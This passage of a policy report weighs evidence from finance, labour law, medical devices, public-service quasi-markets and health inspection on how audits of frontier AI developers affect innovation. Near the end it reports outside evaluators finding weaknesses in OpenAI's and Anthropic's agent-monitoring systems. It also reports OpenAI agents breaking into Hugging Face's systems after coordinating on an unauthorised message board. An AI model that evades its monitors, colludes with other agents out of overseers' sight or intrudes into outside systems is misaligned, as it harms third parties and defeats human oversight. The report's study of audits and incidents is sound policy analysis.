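However, *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (Gao and Zhang, 2019), which uses the same threshold, reports that companies subject to section 404 produced significantly fewer patents, and received fewer citations to them, than exempt companies. The loss was greater at companies that were short of money, yet Albuquerque and Zhu found that section 404 led such companies to invest more.

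The two results could both be right. A company can spend more on machinery and research while producing fewer inventions, perhaps because its engineers are busy documenting controls or its managers prefer safe projects. Patents also take years to appear, and Albuquerque and Zhu's data end only about a year after the first companies complied. Neither explanation has much direct support. Of the innovation studies here, these two come closest to testing the effect of audits, although section 404 covers more than the outside audit. Together they don't settle whether that effect is positive or negative.

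The two studies agree more closely about litigation risk. Gao and Zhang found that patents fell more at companies with a high risk of litigation, and Albuquerque and Zhu found more investment at companies with a low risk. The harm to innovation may therefore depend partly on who can use an audit report in court. Cooley sees such use as one of the dangers of the Illinois reports.

### French companies with 49 employees

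*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) provides the clearest evidence of how a size threshold can affect innovation, although it studies labour regulation rather than auditing. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties.

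The share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees. Companies of that size might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the study also examined how companies responded to growing demand in their export markets. Companies usually respond by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They seem to have passed up a chance to grow because growth would have subjected them to the regulations that start at 50 employees.

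Aghion and colleagues, using an economic model fitted to the French data, estimate that the regulations act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent. That would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Most of the loss comes from companies that innovate less once they reach a certain size, because the rules make further growth less profitable.

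The regulations reduced only incremental innovation, meaning small improvements. This makes sense if crossing the 50-employee threshold costs a company a fixed amount. Suppose it costs €300,000. An improvement worth €200,000 is no longer worth making if it would push the company past the threshold, but an invention worth €5 million still is. Classifying patents by how often later patents cited them and by how new their wording was gave the same result. However, an earlier study that compared countries found that job-protection laws reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

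If the same pattern did hold for AI, an audit threshold would discourage a mid-sized developer from making modest improvements but not from attempting a big leap. That could be bad for safety, because people usually worry about the big leaps. The 5.7 per cent figure does not apply to AI, because the French rules affect companies across the whole economy, while frontier audits would cover only a handful.

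### Pioneers and followers in medical devices

Economists have also measured the effect of waiting for official approval. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied medical devices that need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold. She found that the first company to bring a new type of device to the FDA spent 34 per cent longer in the process than the companies that followed. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Stern put the cost of the delay at more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the Smith School of Business' summary of a talk she gave, describes the 7 per cent as a share of the device's expected lifetime revenue instead,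 so the figure is best treated as rough.

New types of medical device took longer to approve because neither applicants nor the FDA knew what evidence would be enough. The novelty of the technology itself had little effect on approval times. In nine cases where the FDA published guidance for a type of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months. Smaller companies seem to have responded to the delays by letting others go first. The share of companies short of money was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers.

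Even an annual audit, which doesn't delay any product, might create some of the same uncertainty. The first developer to go through a new kind of audit will have to guess what the auditor wants to see, while later developers can copy what worked.

Clear published criteria would save everyone some of that guessing and would help smaller developers most. But in the multitask model, a precise list draws effort away from everything not on it. A reasonable compromise might be for auditors to publish what developers must prove and how strong the proof must be, but let them choose the method.

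*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some medical devices. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. When it moved established types, such as soft contact lenses, from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and device submissions rose by 140 to 315 per cent compared with similar devices. The number of newcomers to the market rose by 600 per cent. Smaller companies with little regulatory experience accounted for the largest increases in innovation. Serious injuries and other serious adverse events did not rise significantly.

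Moving devices from the middle regulatory class to the lightest one had a smaller effect on patents, but serious adverse events fell and companies did more safety-related research. Rogers attributes much of this to the threat of lawsuits. Complying with the middle class's requirements had given manufacturers a legal defence when patients sued, and removing the requirements removed that defence. The safety gains were concentrated in larger companies, which had more to lose in court than small companies that could go bankrupt.

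California's SB 813 could instead reduce developers' effort on safety, because it lets them use an audit in their legal defence. That protection is weak, so the effect may be slight, but stronger protection could make audited companies less careful.

These results may not justify lighter rules for AI, because Rogers studied established types of device, while people are still discovering how frontier models can fail. Rogers warns that relaxing review of a device at that early stage may increase risk.

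### How audits could encourage innovation

An audit can increase the demand for a new product by making buyers less afraid of it. Suppose a hospital would gain $1 million from an AI system that works properly and lose $5 million from one with a serious fault. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a fault, it expects to lose money:

0.8 × $1 million − 0.2 × $5 million = −$200,000

If a credible audit lowered that chance to 10 per cent, the hospital would expect to gain $400,000 and would probably buy the system. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to make people more confident about investing in and using frontier AI, especially in high-stakes parts of the economy, though for AI this is still only a prediction.

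Medical devices provide some evidence of how audit requirements affect innovation, although the requirements studied were for tests of products rather than audits of companies. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared devices in the United States and the European Union, where testing requirements were looser. The comparison suggested that buyers learned something valuable from the stricter American tests, but testing also delayed products and made it more expensive to enter the market.

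Lenders' behaviour after section 404 is more relevant. Albuquerque and Zhu found that companies just above the threshold got larger bank loans and put up less collateral than those below it. Banks apparently trusted the audited companies more, and their lending decisions are better evidence of trust than survey answers. This doesn't show that customers would respond the same way, and banks read a borrower's accounts much more carefully than most people will read an AI audit.

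Audits might also make safety research more profitable. If customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, a developer that spends an extra $50 million on safety can't charge more for its model, and a rival that saves the money can undercut it. A trustworthy audit would let the safer company prove that its model is safer. But customers would pay more only for the kinds of safety that the audit can detect, so the multitask problem would remain.

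Deeper audits could also advance safety methods, because they need tools that don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse material too sensitive to hand over and give the auditors only its summary. Such a system would have to be invented, in a form that auditors could trust and developers could not manipulate. In theory, a law that required such checks would create paying customers for the tools. Brundage and colleagues also call for investment in research on making AI systems easier to audit, which suggests that they don't expect demand alone to produce the tools in time.

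### Fixing standards too early

The argument about rigid rules matters especially in AI because nobody yet knows what good safety practice looks like. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, warns that premature regulation, or even pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. But he doesn't recommend waiting for mature standards, since they could take decades and the risks may arrive sooner.

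Karnofsky's solution is to develop safety practices the way technology companies develop products, by releasing a rough version early and improving it. He points to the companies' if-then commitments, in which they commit to particular safeguards if a model becomes able to do something dangerous. Google DeepMind described its first framework as exploratory and expected to change it. Karnofsky would like critics to complain less about the lack of rigour in such documents and more about how rarely companies revise them or answer the questions they leave open.

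If an audit penalises every departure from a company's framework, the company will be slow to make experimental commitments. An auditor could instead check how often the company revised its framework, what it had learned, and whether the changes strengthened or weakened its commitments. A company might claim to have learned something when it is only dropping an inconvenient commitment, so the auditor would need to see the reasons recorded at the time.

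Brundage and colleagues list the danger of audits becoming a checkbox exercise, or falling behind the industry, among the most urgent problems. Under their proposal, auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods, set their own measures and widen the investigation in response to what they find. They also want procedures to be automated and repeatable wherever possible, which makes audits cheaper and easier to compare. But developers can prepare more easily for repeatable tests, so an auditor who relied on them too much would recreate the checkbox exercise.

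*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Rules on uses can indirectly hurt developers, because they raise costs for every business that adopts AI and so can reduce demand for new models. Rules on models often depend on how much computing power went into training. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold, until the law covers companies far from the frontier. Such rules can also miss risks that come from the software around a model.

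One proposal would regulate companies based on something like their annual spending on AI research, which its proponents think would cover only five to ten American companies. A startup could then train an unusual model without checking whether it had crossed a technical threshold. However, a small company could one day build something dangerous on a modest budget. Illinois combines a technical threshold, based on computing power, with a company-level one, based on revenue. As more companies become able to afford 10^26 operations, the revenue test will increasingly determine which of them are audited.

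Developers disagree about how much outside rules slow innovation. When the European Union published its Code of Practice in July 2025, Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code went further than the law behind it and would slow the development and use of frontier models in Europe. Google signed but warned that slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could also slow them. xAI called parts of the Code harmful to innovation but signed the safety and security chapter, which deals with outside evaluators. In 2026, OpenAI supported the audit requirement in the federal bill.

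These statements are weak evidence of how audit requirements affect innovation. A company that dislikes a rule has an incentive to exaggerate the damage, and a large company may support a rule because its smaller rivals would find it harder to comply.

### Whether slower AI development is a cost

An economist would normally count any fall in innovation as a cost of the audit, but with frontier AI, some people would count slower capability work as a benefit. Karnofsky describes one camp that would delay AI development until risk management can provide high assurance, and another that would delay regulation and let development continue without restrictions. If an audit set capability research back by a month, the first camp might welcome the delay, while the second might object to it.

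Part of their disagreement is about facts. Suppose a month's delay costs the world $5 billion in lost benefits, and the disaster people fear would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points:

$5 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0005

Whether that is plausible depends partly on how much safety researchers could learn during the month without the next model to study. People also disagree about whether money is the right measure, since a month's delay could mean a month without a new medicine, and a large enough disaster would leave nobody alive to compensate.

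The benefit of slowing AI development depends on which work slows down and at which companies. If an audit delays safety research and all other work by a month, the world reaches the same dangerous capabilities a month later but no better prepared. If it delays only one developer, that company's rivals still reach them on the original date. Even people who want slower development therefore have little reason to welcome delays caused by duplicate paperwork.

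People who want audits to slow AI development might do better to seek a direct limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in training. The delay an audit causes depends on how good a company's records are and how busy its auditors are, which may have little to do with how dangerous its next model is. Developers would also have less reason to be frank with auditors if they believed the auditors' purpose was to slow them down. A regulator can reduce that suspicion by deciding separately how fast development should go, and by counting delay as a cost in the audit budget unless the time has a stated safety purpose.

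## What intensive oversight did in public-service quasi-markets

Some governments have closely monitored the private organisations that deliver their public services for decades. Australia went further than most with its employment services, which it handed to competing providers in 1998, hoping they would find better ways to get people into work. Eighteen years later, the providers' staff had less freedom to decide how to help people, and the providers had become very alike. It is hard to tell how much the monitoring contributed, because over the same period the government also changed how it paid providers, how it chose them and what it demanded of the unemployed.

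### How a quasi-market works

In a quasi-market, the government pays for a service and competing providers deliver it. According to Bergman (2019), *How and when consumer choice drives efficient competition in publicly funded services*, the government usually keeps overall control, while the providers can be public or private and typically receive a fixed price for each user. Governments hope that competition will make services cheaper and more innovative, as it often does in ordinary markets, without making the services people receive depend on what they can afford.

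*Incentivizing Innovative Entrepreneurship in Quasi-Markets* (Elert and Henrekson, 2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing between providers. In the contracting model, officials choose, and the winner gets a temporary monopoly. A town might give one company the right to run its nursing home for five years. In the freedom-of-choice model, users choose and the public money follows them. A Swedish school loses the funding for every child whose parents move them elsewhere, so it has to keep parents satisfied all the time. The nursing-home company mainly has to satisfy an official when its contract comes up for renewal.

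### Why purchasers monitor

A government that buys a service for somebody else isn't there when the provider delivers it. This matters little for refuse collection, because officials can easily specify the work and check that it was done. They can't easily write a contract that makes nursing-home staff kind. Elert and Henrekson explain that a private owner keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to look for better methods and an equally strong reason to cut any quality the contract doesn't protect.

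Users notice some of this poor quality, but officials may be unable to act on what users tell them. Bergman points out that a consumer can leave a provider on a whim, while a government usually has to rely on evidence that meets a legal standard. This requirement guards against corruption, since an official who could drop a provider on a hunch could also take a bribe to do so. It also leads officials to monitor mainly what leaves a record.

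Paying for results avoids some of these problems but creates others. A provider can concentrate on clients who need little help (creaming) and neglect those who are harder to help (parking). Suppose two employment agencies each take 100 clients and receive $1,000 for every client who finds a job.

| | Agency with easy clients | Agency with difficult clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who find a job | 75 | 30 |
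| Clients who would have found one anyway | 70 | 15 |
| Jobs due to the agency | 5 | 15 |
| Payment | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The agency with the easy clients earns two and a half times as much for a third of the benefit. The government could pay more for difficult clients, but then agencies would have a reason to exaggerate how difficult their clients are, and somebody would have to check. An agency could also claim payment for jobs that never existed.

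Monitoring tends to grow after a scandal because a minister who adds a rule can claim to have dealt with the problem. A minister who later removes the rule will be blamed if another fraud follows. The hours that honest providers lose to the rule are spread across hundreds of offices and seldom make the news. In Bergman's view, the most fundamental problem of contracting out welfare services is that a control system strict enough to stop dishonest providers can easily become too burdensome for honest ones.

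### Australia's employment services

Australia launched its quasi-market, Job Network, in May 1998. More than 300 private, community and government-owned providers won the first contracts (Considine, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2019, *Locked-in or Locked-out*). The government paid them partly for providing services and partly for getting people into jobs or training. It mostly let them choose their own methods, which policy researchers call a black box arrangement.

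Some providers abused this freedom. They focused on the clients who were easiest to place in work and neglected the hardest, and a few even invented jobs to collect payments. From 2003 the government began to specify what services clients should receive and how often, and it made providers record their work in a central computer system that officials could read. Officials also became more willing to take money back from providers that had misused their discretion. The government tightened control partly because of fraud, but also to make sure that unemployed people met the conditions for their benefits, such as looking for work, which providers had to document.

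The way providers competed changed at about the same time. They had been bidding on price, and some had bid too little to pay for proper help for the most disadvantaged jobseekers. The government fixed the prices and set up an Employment Fund, which providers could spend on clients but couldn't keep as profit. It also began to award contracts based on past performance, using the Star Ratings it had introduced in 2001. Each office's rating comes from a confidential statistical formula, and the government periodically moves jobseekers from low-rated providers to high-rated ones.

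Job Network reduced the average cost of getting somebody into work, but it seems to have done much less for people who were hard to place. According to Power to Persuade's *Issues in market-based reform of human services*, a 2016 policy article, long-term unemployed people's chances of moving into work had not improved in two decades of market reform.

Two later governments tried to restore some flexibility. In 2009 a Labor government replaced Job Network with Job Services Australia, which meant about 320,000 jobseekers had to change provider. The government promised to end Job Network's one-size-fits-all approach and gave agencies more say over each client's plan. But providers were subject to more than 3,000 pages of official guidelines, and by the end of the new programme, administration cost A$259.3 million a year, or 21 per cent of all programme costs. Not all of this was for monitoring,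 since a government also has to run tenders and negotiate contracts.

The conservative Coalition government that introduced the next system, Jobactive, in 2015 also complained about red tape. It let providers propose their own service models in their bids, but these had to include certain guaranteed services, and more than 30 guideline documents still applied. It raised the share of funding that depended on results from a third to more than half. Only 44 agencies won contracts. Considine and colleagues suggest that smaller nonprofits, with little money in reserve, would find it harder to take on the financial risk.

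### What frontline staff reported

The best evidence on what happened inside the agencies comes from a survey that Australian researchers repeated over almost two decades. *Quasi-Markets and Service Delivery Flexibility Following a Decade of Employment Assistance Reform* (Considine, Lewis and O'Sullivan, 2011) compares the answers from 1998 and 2008. Work had become markedly more routine and standardised, which the paper attributes to more detailed external regulation and stricter business methods inside the agencies.

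The researchers surveyed frontline staff again in 2012, under Job Services Australia, and in 2016, under Jobactive. The main changes were:

| Frontline staff survey | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard programme rules determine decisions a great deal | 18% | 27% | 31% |
| Jobseekers' preferences strongly influence recommended activities | 12% | 19% | 19% |
| Questions, out of 113, that for-profit and nonprofit staff answered differently | 24 | 8 | 11 |

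The share of staff who felt free to decide what to do with clients fell from just under 63 per cent in 2008 to below 50 per cent in 2016. Considine and colleagues explain the growing influence of jobseekers' preferences as shallow tailoring, in which the rules determine which activities are available and when, and clients choose among them. Other measures hardly changed. In 2008, almost 79 per cent of staff said that all their clients received a similar service, and this share did not change significantly afterwards.

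The last row counts the statistically significant differences between charities and companies. If the researchers used the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about six such differences in 113 questions, so the 2012 count was hardly higher than one would expect from two identical groups. Staff at charities and companies had come to give similar answers about how they punished missed appointments, how much discretion they had, how they divided their time between tasks such as documenting compliance and meeting jobseekers, and what they believed their work was for.

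The Employment Fund is the clearest example of how auditing may have caused this. Agency managers told a Senate inquiry that their consultants would buy only a narrow range of things with the money because they feared officials would demand it back. A consultant who thought bad teeth were the main thing keeping a client out of work would have to decide whether paying for a dentist was worth that risk. A training course would be much easier to defend to an auditor, even if the client had already taken several.

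The surveys have weaknesses. *From Entitlement to Experiment* (Lewis, Considine and colleagues, 2016) reports 1,233 usable responses from 3,507 eligible staff, a rate of 35 per cent, and managers sent out the invitations. Staff may misjudge their own freedom, though this shouldn't affect the trend if they misjudge it equally in every survey. Two industry bodies representing providers, which have an interest in lighter rules, helped to fund the research. The surveys also measured discretion rather than innovation. Staff with plenty of discretion may do nothing new with it or use it to avoid difficult clients, and some methods may have become standard because they work.

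A parliamentary committee reached a harsher conclusion than the researchers. In a media release from the Parliament of Australia (2023), its chair, Julian Hill, described the system as outsourced "social security compliance management" that sometimes found somebody a job. The committee still wanted oversight. Parliament of Australia's *Regulation, accreditation and oversight*, a chapter of the committee's report, recommends checks in proportion to risk and more use of payroll data that employers already send to the government. Using those data can make checks both less burdensome and stricter, because a provider doesn't have to collect payslips to prove that a client has worked for thirteen weeks and can't claim payment for a job that doesn't exist.

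### Britain and Denmark

Britain tried a purer version of the black box in its Work Programme from 2011. The government largely let providers choose their methods and paid them mostly for getting people into lasting jobs. FE News' *Siobhan O’Sullivan discusses the differences between the Australian and UK employability systems*, from a 2012 conference, reports that O'Sullivan, one of the Australian researchers, saw less red tape and more innovation in the British system. The programme was only about a year old, so this was an early impression rather than a finding about results.

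Providers still gamed the system when they were left alone. The government offered higher payments for people who were harder to help, but the National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, reported in 2014 that providers planned to spend less than half as much on each of these clients as they had proposed in their bids. Providers parked these clients because they had worked out that helping them would probably cost more than it earned. The accounts were honest, and an auditor who checked every claim for payment would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was the prices.

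Denmark began contracting out part of its employment service in 2003 and kept a public service alongside the private providers. Danish researchers Thomas Bredgaard and Flemming Larsen compared the Danish system with those in Australia and the Netherlands, and doubted that quasi-markets had delivered what their supporters promised. They saw the cost of writing and monitoring contracts as an unavoidable result of contracting out. The Danish case is weak evidence about the effects of monitoring, because the mix of public and private provision could also have affected how much providers innovated or gamed the rules.

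### Hospitals and laboratories

A new way of paying hospitals can create work for auditors, as it did in England. In the 2000s the National Health Service replaced locally negotiated block contracts, which covered a broad quantity of care for an agreed sum, with national prices for each treatment. For a study published in 2007, Giorgia Marini and Andrew Street interviewed staff at hospitals and at the local bodies that bought care from them. They found that negotiating prices had become cheaper, but the extra costs of controlling the volume of treatment, collecting data, and monitoring and enforcing contracts outweighed the saving. The interviewees still preferred the new system.

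The extra monitoring makes sense given the new incentives. When each operation has its own price, a hospital can earn more by recording a simple operation as a complicated one, which it can't do under a block contract, so the buyer has to start checking the records. The payment rule created the need for auditors, but someone who measured only the monitoring and the cost might conclude that the auditors had made the system expensive.

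A smaller study from Finland points in a similar direction. *The impact of quasi-markets on processes and factors affecting the costs* (2016) used data from 2007 to 2011 to compare a laboratory run as part of local government with the same laboratory after it became an autonomous municipal enterprise. The quasi-market increased the factors that make contracting costly and reduced willingness to form new market relationships. But monitoring was at most one part of the reorganisation, so this case study provides little evidence of how much of the effect came from oversight.

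### Inspections of English health and care

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects and rates hospitals, family doctors and care homes in England. Its inspections are more like an AI audit than contract monitoring is, because an outside body examines an organisation's practices and publishes its findings. They are a good test of whether intensive inspection makes services safer, and the results are disappointing.

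In a 2019 paper, Ana Cristina Castro-Avila, Karen Bloor and Carl Thompson studied how inspections affected two common harms in acute hospitals, pressure ulcers and falls that injured patients. They compared rates before and after inspections under two regimes, and used comparison groups to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. The rate of harmful falls was already improving before the CQC announced its inspections, and neither the announcement nor the visit changed the trend. Overall, they found no clear benefit for either harm.

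In a 2018 report for the King's Fund, a health charity, and Alliance Manchester Business School, Richard Smithson and colleagues drew on interviews with regulators and providers and on performance data from several services, including emergency departments, maternity care and family doctors. Inspections and ratings had small and mixed effects on the performance measures. The interviews suggested that inspection can influence providers in many ways, including through their preparations beforehand and their relationships with individual inspectors.

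Inspection may still help in ways that these comparisons would miss. If every hospital improves its procedures because it knows inspectors will eventually come, standards could rise everywhere, and comparing hospitals before and after their own visits would show little of the improvement. A general inspection also covers dozens of subjects, so it might improve how a hospital handles complaints without affecting how often patients fall.

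The random safety inspections in California did much better, perhaps because they were close to a first visit. English hospitals already had managers, professional bodies and other regulators watching them, and staff were trying to prevent falls and ulcers, so one more inspection had less to add. A frontier AI developer before its first serious audit is probably more like the Californian workplaces, but after several years of audits under several laws it could become more like the hospitals.

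### Swedish schools and nursing homes

Sweden began opening its schools and elder care to private providers around 1990, and they now run roughly a fifth of its nursing homes and nearly a third of its secondary schools. Innovation has been modest. Elert and Henrekson mention that control can demoralise providers and stop attempts at change before they start, but they give much more weight to missing information and badly designed institutions.

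Fixed prices are one example. In an ordinary market, a company that invents a better service can charge more for it, and other companies can see from the high price what to copy. A Swedish school can't raise its price, so other schools have to look for a long waiting list instead. Government specifications also limit what providers can try, even if officials enforce them lightly. In nursing homes, the contracting model often gives one provider a local monopoly, so it has no other provider nearby to learn from and residents can't switch. At the time of the study, only 25 of Sweden's 290 municipalities combined these contracts with a choice for users.

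Sweden's schools had nearly the opposite problem to Australia's. In 1994 Sweden introduced a grading system that let teachers set grades with almost no outside checks. Schools needed pupils, and pupils and parents like high grades, so schools had a reason to compete by grading generously. Grades rose faster than knowledge. At independent upper-secondary schools, pupils did relatively worse on externally marked tests than on those their own teachers marked. Elert and Henrekson argue that schools put their creativity into other things because the system didn't reward knowledge. On this account, outside marking, which is a form of monitoring, would encourage useful innovation by letting schools that taught better prove it.

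It is hard to say how much this contributed to the decline in Swedish school results. The decline seems to have started before the market reforms, and Sweden changed its curriculum, teacher training and school administration within a few years of each other.

Nursing homes did somewhat better. Research that Elert and Henrekson review found lower mortality in municipalities that opened the market to private providers. Private homes also did better on processes, such as involving residents in their care plans, but worse on staffing levels and housing standards. These results are mostly about competition and ownership, and none of the research compares light with heavy monitoring. The argument about information is plausible but rests on theory with Swedish examples rather than a direct test.

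### Audited services and evaluated services

An audit can confirm that a provider met a standard without showing whether the service helped anyone. That requires an evaluation, which measures what happened to the people who used the service. In *The Inspection of Marketised Models*, Ahearn and Parsell (2025) studied which Australian services get audits and which get evaluations. They searched the websites of 50 of the country's largest nonprofit providers for mentions of either, and interviewed 20 senior people and experts in the sector.

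Services that operate as quasi-markets, such as elder care and disability support, mostly had audits. Providers there receive a fixed price per unit of service and keep any surplus. Evaluations were more common in services that relied on block grants, such as help for homeless people or families in crisis. In those services, the government covers agreed expenses and the provider doesn't profit from cutting them. The interviews suggested that innovation meant different things in the two kinds of service. In the block-grant services it meant changing people's lives more effectively, while one participant thought that government mainly wanted the quasi-market services to become cheaper and cheaper.

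Audits of the marketised services were intensive. One participant described a team arriving unannounced and staying for up to four days to check every relevant standard. The same person thought that good audit results generally went with better lives for residents, but that a service could meet every standard without giving people dignity or choice, or fail the audit while giving people what they wanted. National inquiries into elder care and disability services later uncovered neglect and abuse, despite the audits. Auditors have since begun to interview more of the people who use these services.

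The cause of this pattern is uncertain. Ahearn and Parsell hypothesise that the public accepts services for people it considers deserving, such as the elderly, so governments only check that providers deliver them, while providers serving less popular groups have to keep proving that their services are worthwhile. Nobody has tested this. The sample also consisted of large nonprofits describing themselves on their own websites, and the inquiries criticised those organisations less than private and small providers. Without a comparable unaudited elder-care system, it is impossible to tell how much abuse the audits prevented.

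The Illinois audit has the same limit. An auditor would need something like an evaluation, such as trying to break through a developer's safeguards, to find out whether they reduce the danger.

### Whether monitoring caused the loss of flexibility

The Australian researchers don't claim to have proved what made the providers so alike. Their surveys followed one country through many reforms at once, with no comparison group. The order of events does help rule out, or at least weaken, some explanations.

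Price competition can explain the fall in staff discretion only in the early years. Bidding on price may well have pushed providers towards cheap, standard services before 2003, but the government had stopped it years before the 2008 survey, and discretion kept falling after that.

The share of staff who said that standard rules largely determined their decisions rose by 13 percentage points between 2008 and 2016. Nine of those points came by 2012, so the shift to payment by results in 2015 came too late to explain most of the change. The earlier payment rules and the Star Ratings are harder to rule out as causes, because they were in force throughout. Suppose a new method had an even chance of raising a provider's results by 20 per cent or lowering them by 10 per cent. The average gain would be 5 per cent, so society would want the provider to try it. But if a 10 per cent fall would take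 the provider's rating below the level it needed to keep its clients, a sensible manager would stick to the old method, even without audits.

The government tightened its rules largely because providers had cheated, and the cheating would probably have continued otherwise. Some of the discretion that staff lost had allowed them to neglect people. The early black-box years therefore don't show how a lightly monitored market would have performed with honest providers.

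Welfare policy also changed. Governments increasingly required unemployed people to prove that they were looking for work, and the resulting paperwork would have made staff's jobs more rigid even if nobody had audited the providers. Staff also often moved between providers and took their habits with them. By 2016, 48 per cent had worked in the sector for more than five years, but only 19 per cent had been with the same employer for that long. Providers may also have copied successful rivals because nobody really knew what gets people into work.

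Flexibility did not recover when Jobactive relaxed some rules, although one might expect it to have done so if heavy monitoring was the main cause. Considine and colleagues think standardisation quickly becomes locked in once it starts, at least where the government doesn't trust its providers. The remaining rules may also have been too heavy for the change to matter, or the new payment system may have cancelled out the benefit.

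Monitoring probably contributed. The testimony about the Employment Fund directly links fear of auditors to narrower help for clients, and the detailed rules limited what staff could do. But nobody has measured how much monitoring contributed compared with payments, ratings and welfare policy. Finding out would take an experiment in which the government relaxed the rules in randomly chosen regions, kept payments the same everywhere, and compared the methods providers tried and the number of people who found work.

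### What carries over to AI developers

Oversight of AI also seems likely to grow after scandals. If an audited developer causes a serious accident, legislators will face the same pressure as Australian ministers did, and they will find it much easier to add a requirement than to remove one. The Australian guidelines covered work that changes slowly, so a rule about how often to meet a jobseeker can stay sensible for ten years. A rule that requires a particular test of an AI model may be useless after one year.

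AI developers might also become more alike. There are only a few of them, employees often move between them, and the first safety framework to pass an audit will be attractive to copy. Copying would help if it spread a good way of protecting model weights. But if every developer relied on the same test for dangerous behaviour, a flaw in that test would affect the whole industry. That would be more dangerous than 32 agencies all running the same training course, which at worst wastes a lot of people's time.

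Frontier developers should be less afraid of auditors than Australian providers were. A single government department bought everything an Australian provider sold, set the price and decided how many clients it got. A frontier developer can lose a dispute with its auditor and still keep millions of customers. This makes it easier for developers to keep experimenting, but also to ignore criticism. They would have more reason to fear auditors if large customers or insurers all began to require the same clean audit report.

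The two sets of rules also cover different parts of the business. Australia regulated the service, so stricter rules directly restricted what providers could offer. The Illinois audit covers catastrophic risk and doesn't restrict most of a developer's products. If it makes anything rigid, it will mostly be the company's safety work, consistent with the multitask model, in which effort shifts to whatever an auditor can count. If safety teams stopped looking for new dangers as a result, the loss would be much greater than if coding assistants became more uniform.

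The Swedish remedy, freedom of choice, is much less useful for AI. A resident's family can see that a nursing home is unpleasant and move her out. The victims of a crime committed with an AI model may never have been customers of the company that built it, and the criminals who used it probably had no reason to switch to another. Customers can leave a developer whose models are slow or unreliable, but auditors have to protect people who never chose to use them. Bergman similarly suggests that users of welfare services judge whether staff treat them with respect, while the government checks medical safety.

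AI audits will be harder to study than employment services. Employment-service providers had few trade secrets, and thousands of their staff did roughly the same job, so researchers could give them all the same questionnaire. Frontier developers have reasons to keep outsiders away from their methods, and a survey of five companies can't support much statistical analysis. Researchers could still usefully survey safety staff at each developer over time, asking how free they are to pursue an unexpected result, how many hours they spend on documentation, and whether they have dropped any experiments because they would be hard to explain to an auditor. The first survey would have to take place before the Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028, to record what these companies were like without it.

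## What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators deep access

Banks, factories and job agencies provide only indirect evidence of how a frontier developer would react to intensive auditing. The first direct evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators examine their internal systems from inside the company. OpenAI had let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but with much shallower access.

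By early December, evaluators had published results from only three short exercises and had agreed to several longer ones. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, took part in all three short exercises with the companies' consent. These cases show what a willing company and an experienced evaluator can do together, but a company with something to hide might behave very differently.

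The earliest of the three exercises was at Anthropic. METR reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The staff member found several new weaknesses. The other two exercises were at OpenAI that summer.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

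The researchers found flaws, and OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches when they published a short summary on 22 October. Checking the patches should take much less time than finding the flaws did, because the researchers already know where to look. The findings also went out of date quickly, because they cover the system as it was on or before 21 July and OpenAI was expanding it while the researchers worked.

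One or two people found new weaknesses in three weeks at both companies, which fits the evidence from Californian workplaces that a first inspection can achieve a lot. The result doesn't show how much the deep access contributed, because no second team had the same three weeks with less access.

The visible time commitment was small. Two people working 40 hours a week for three weeks put in 240 hours. If each had a full-time escort, supervision would have taken another 240 hours of OpenAI staff time. The published accounts don't say how long supervision actually took, or how many hours engineers spent answering questions and making repairs.

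### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

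The original plan gave the researchers two days, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They noticed gaps in the data and received more complete transcripts only on their third visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written their report from much poorer evidence.

The evaluators also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones reports that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One evaluator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With so little time, more people or better tools would have helped more than wider access.

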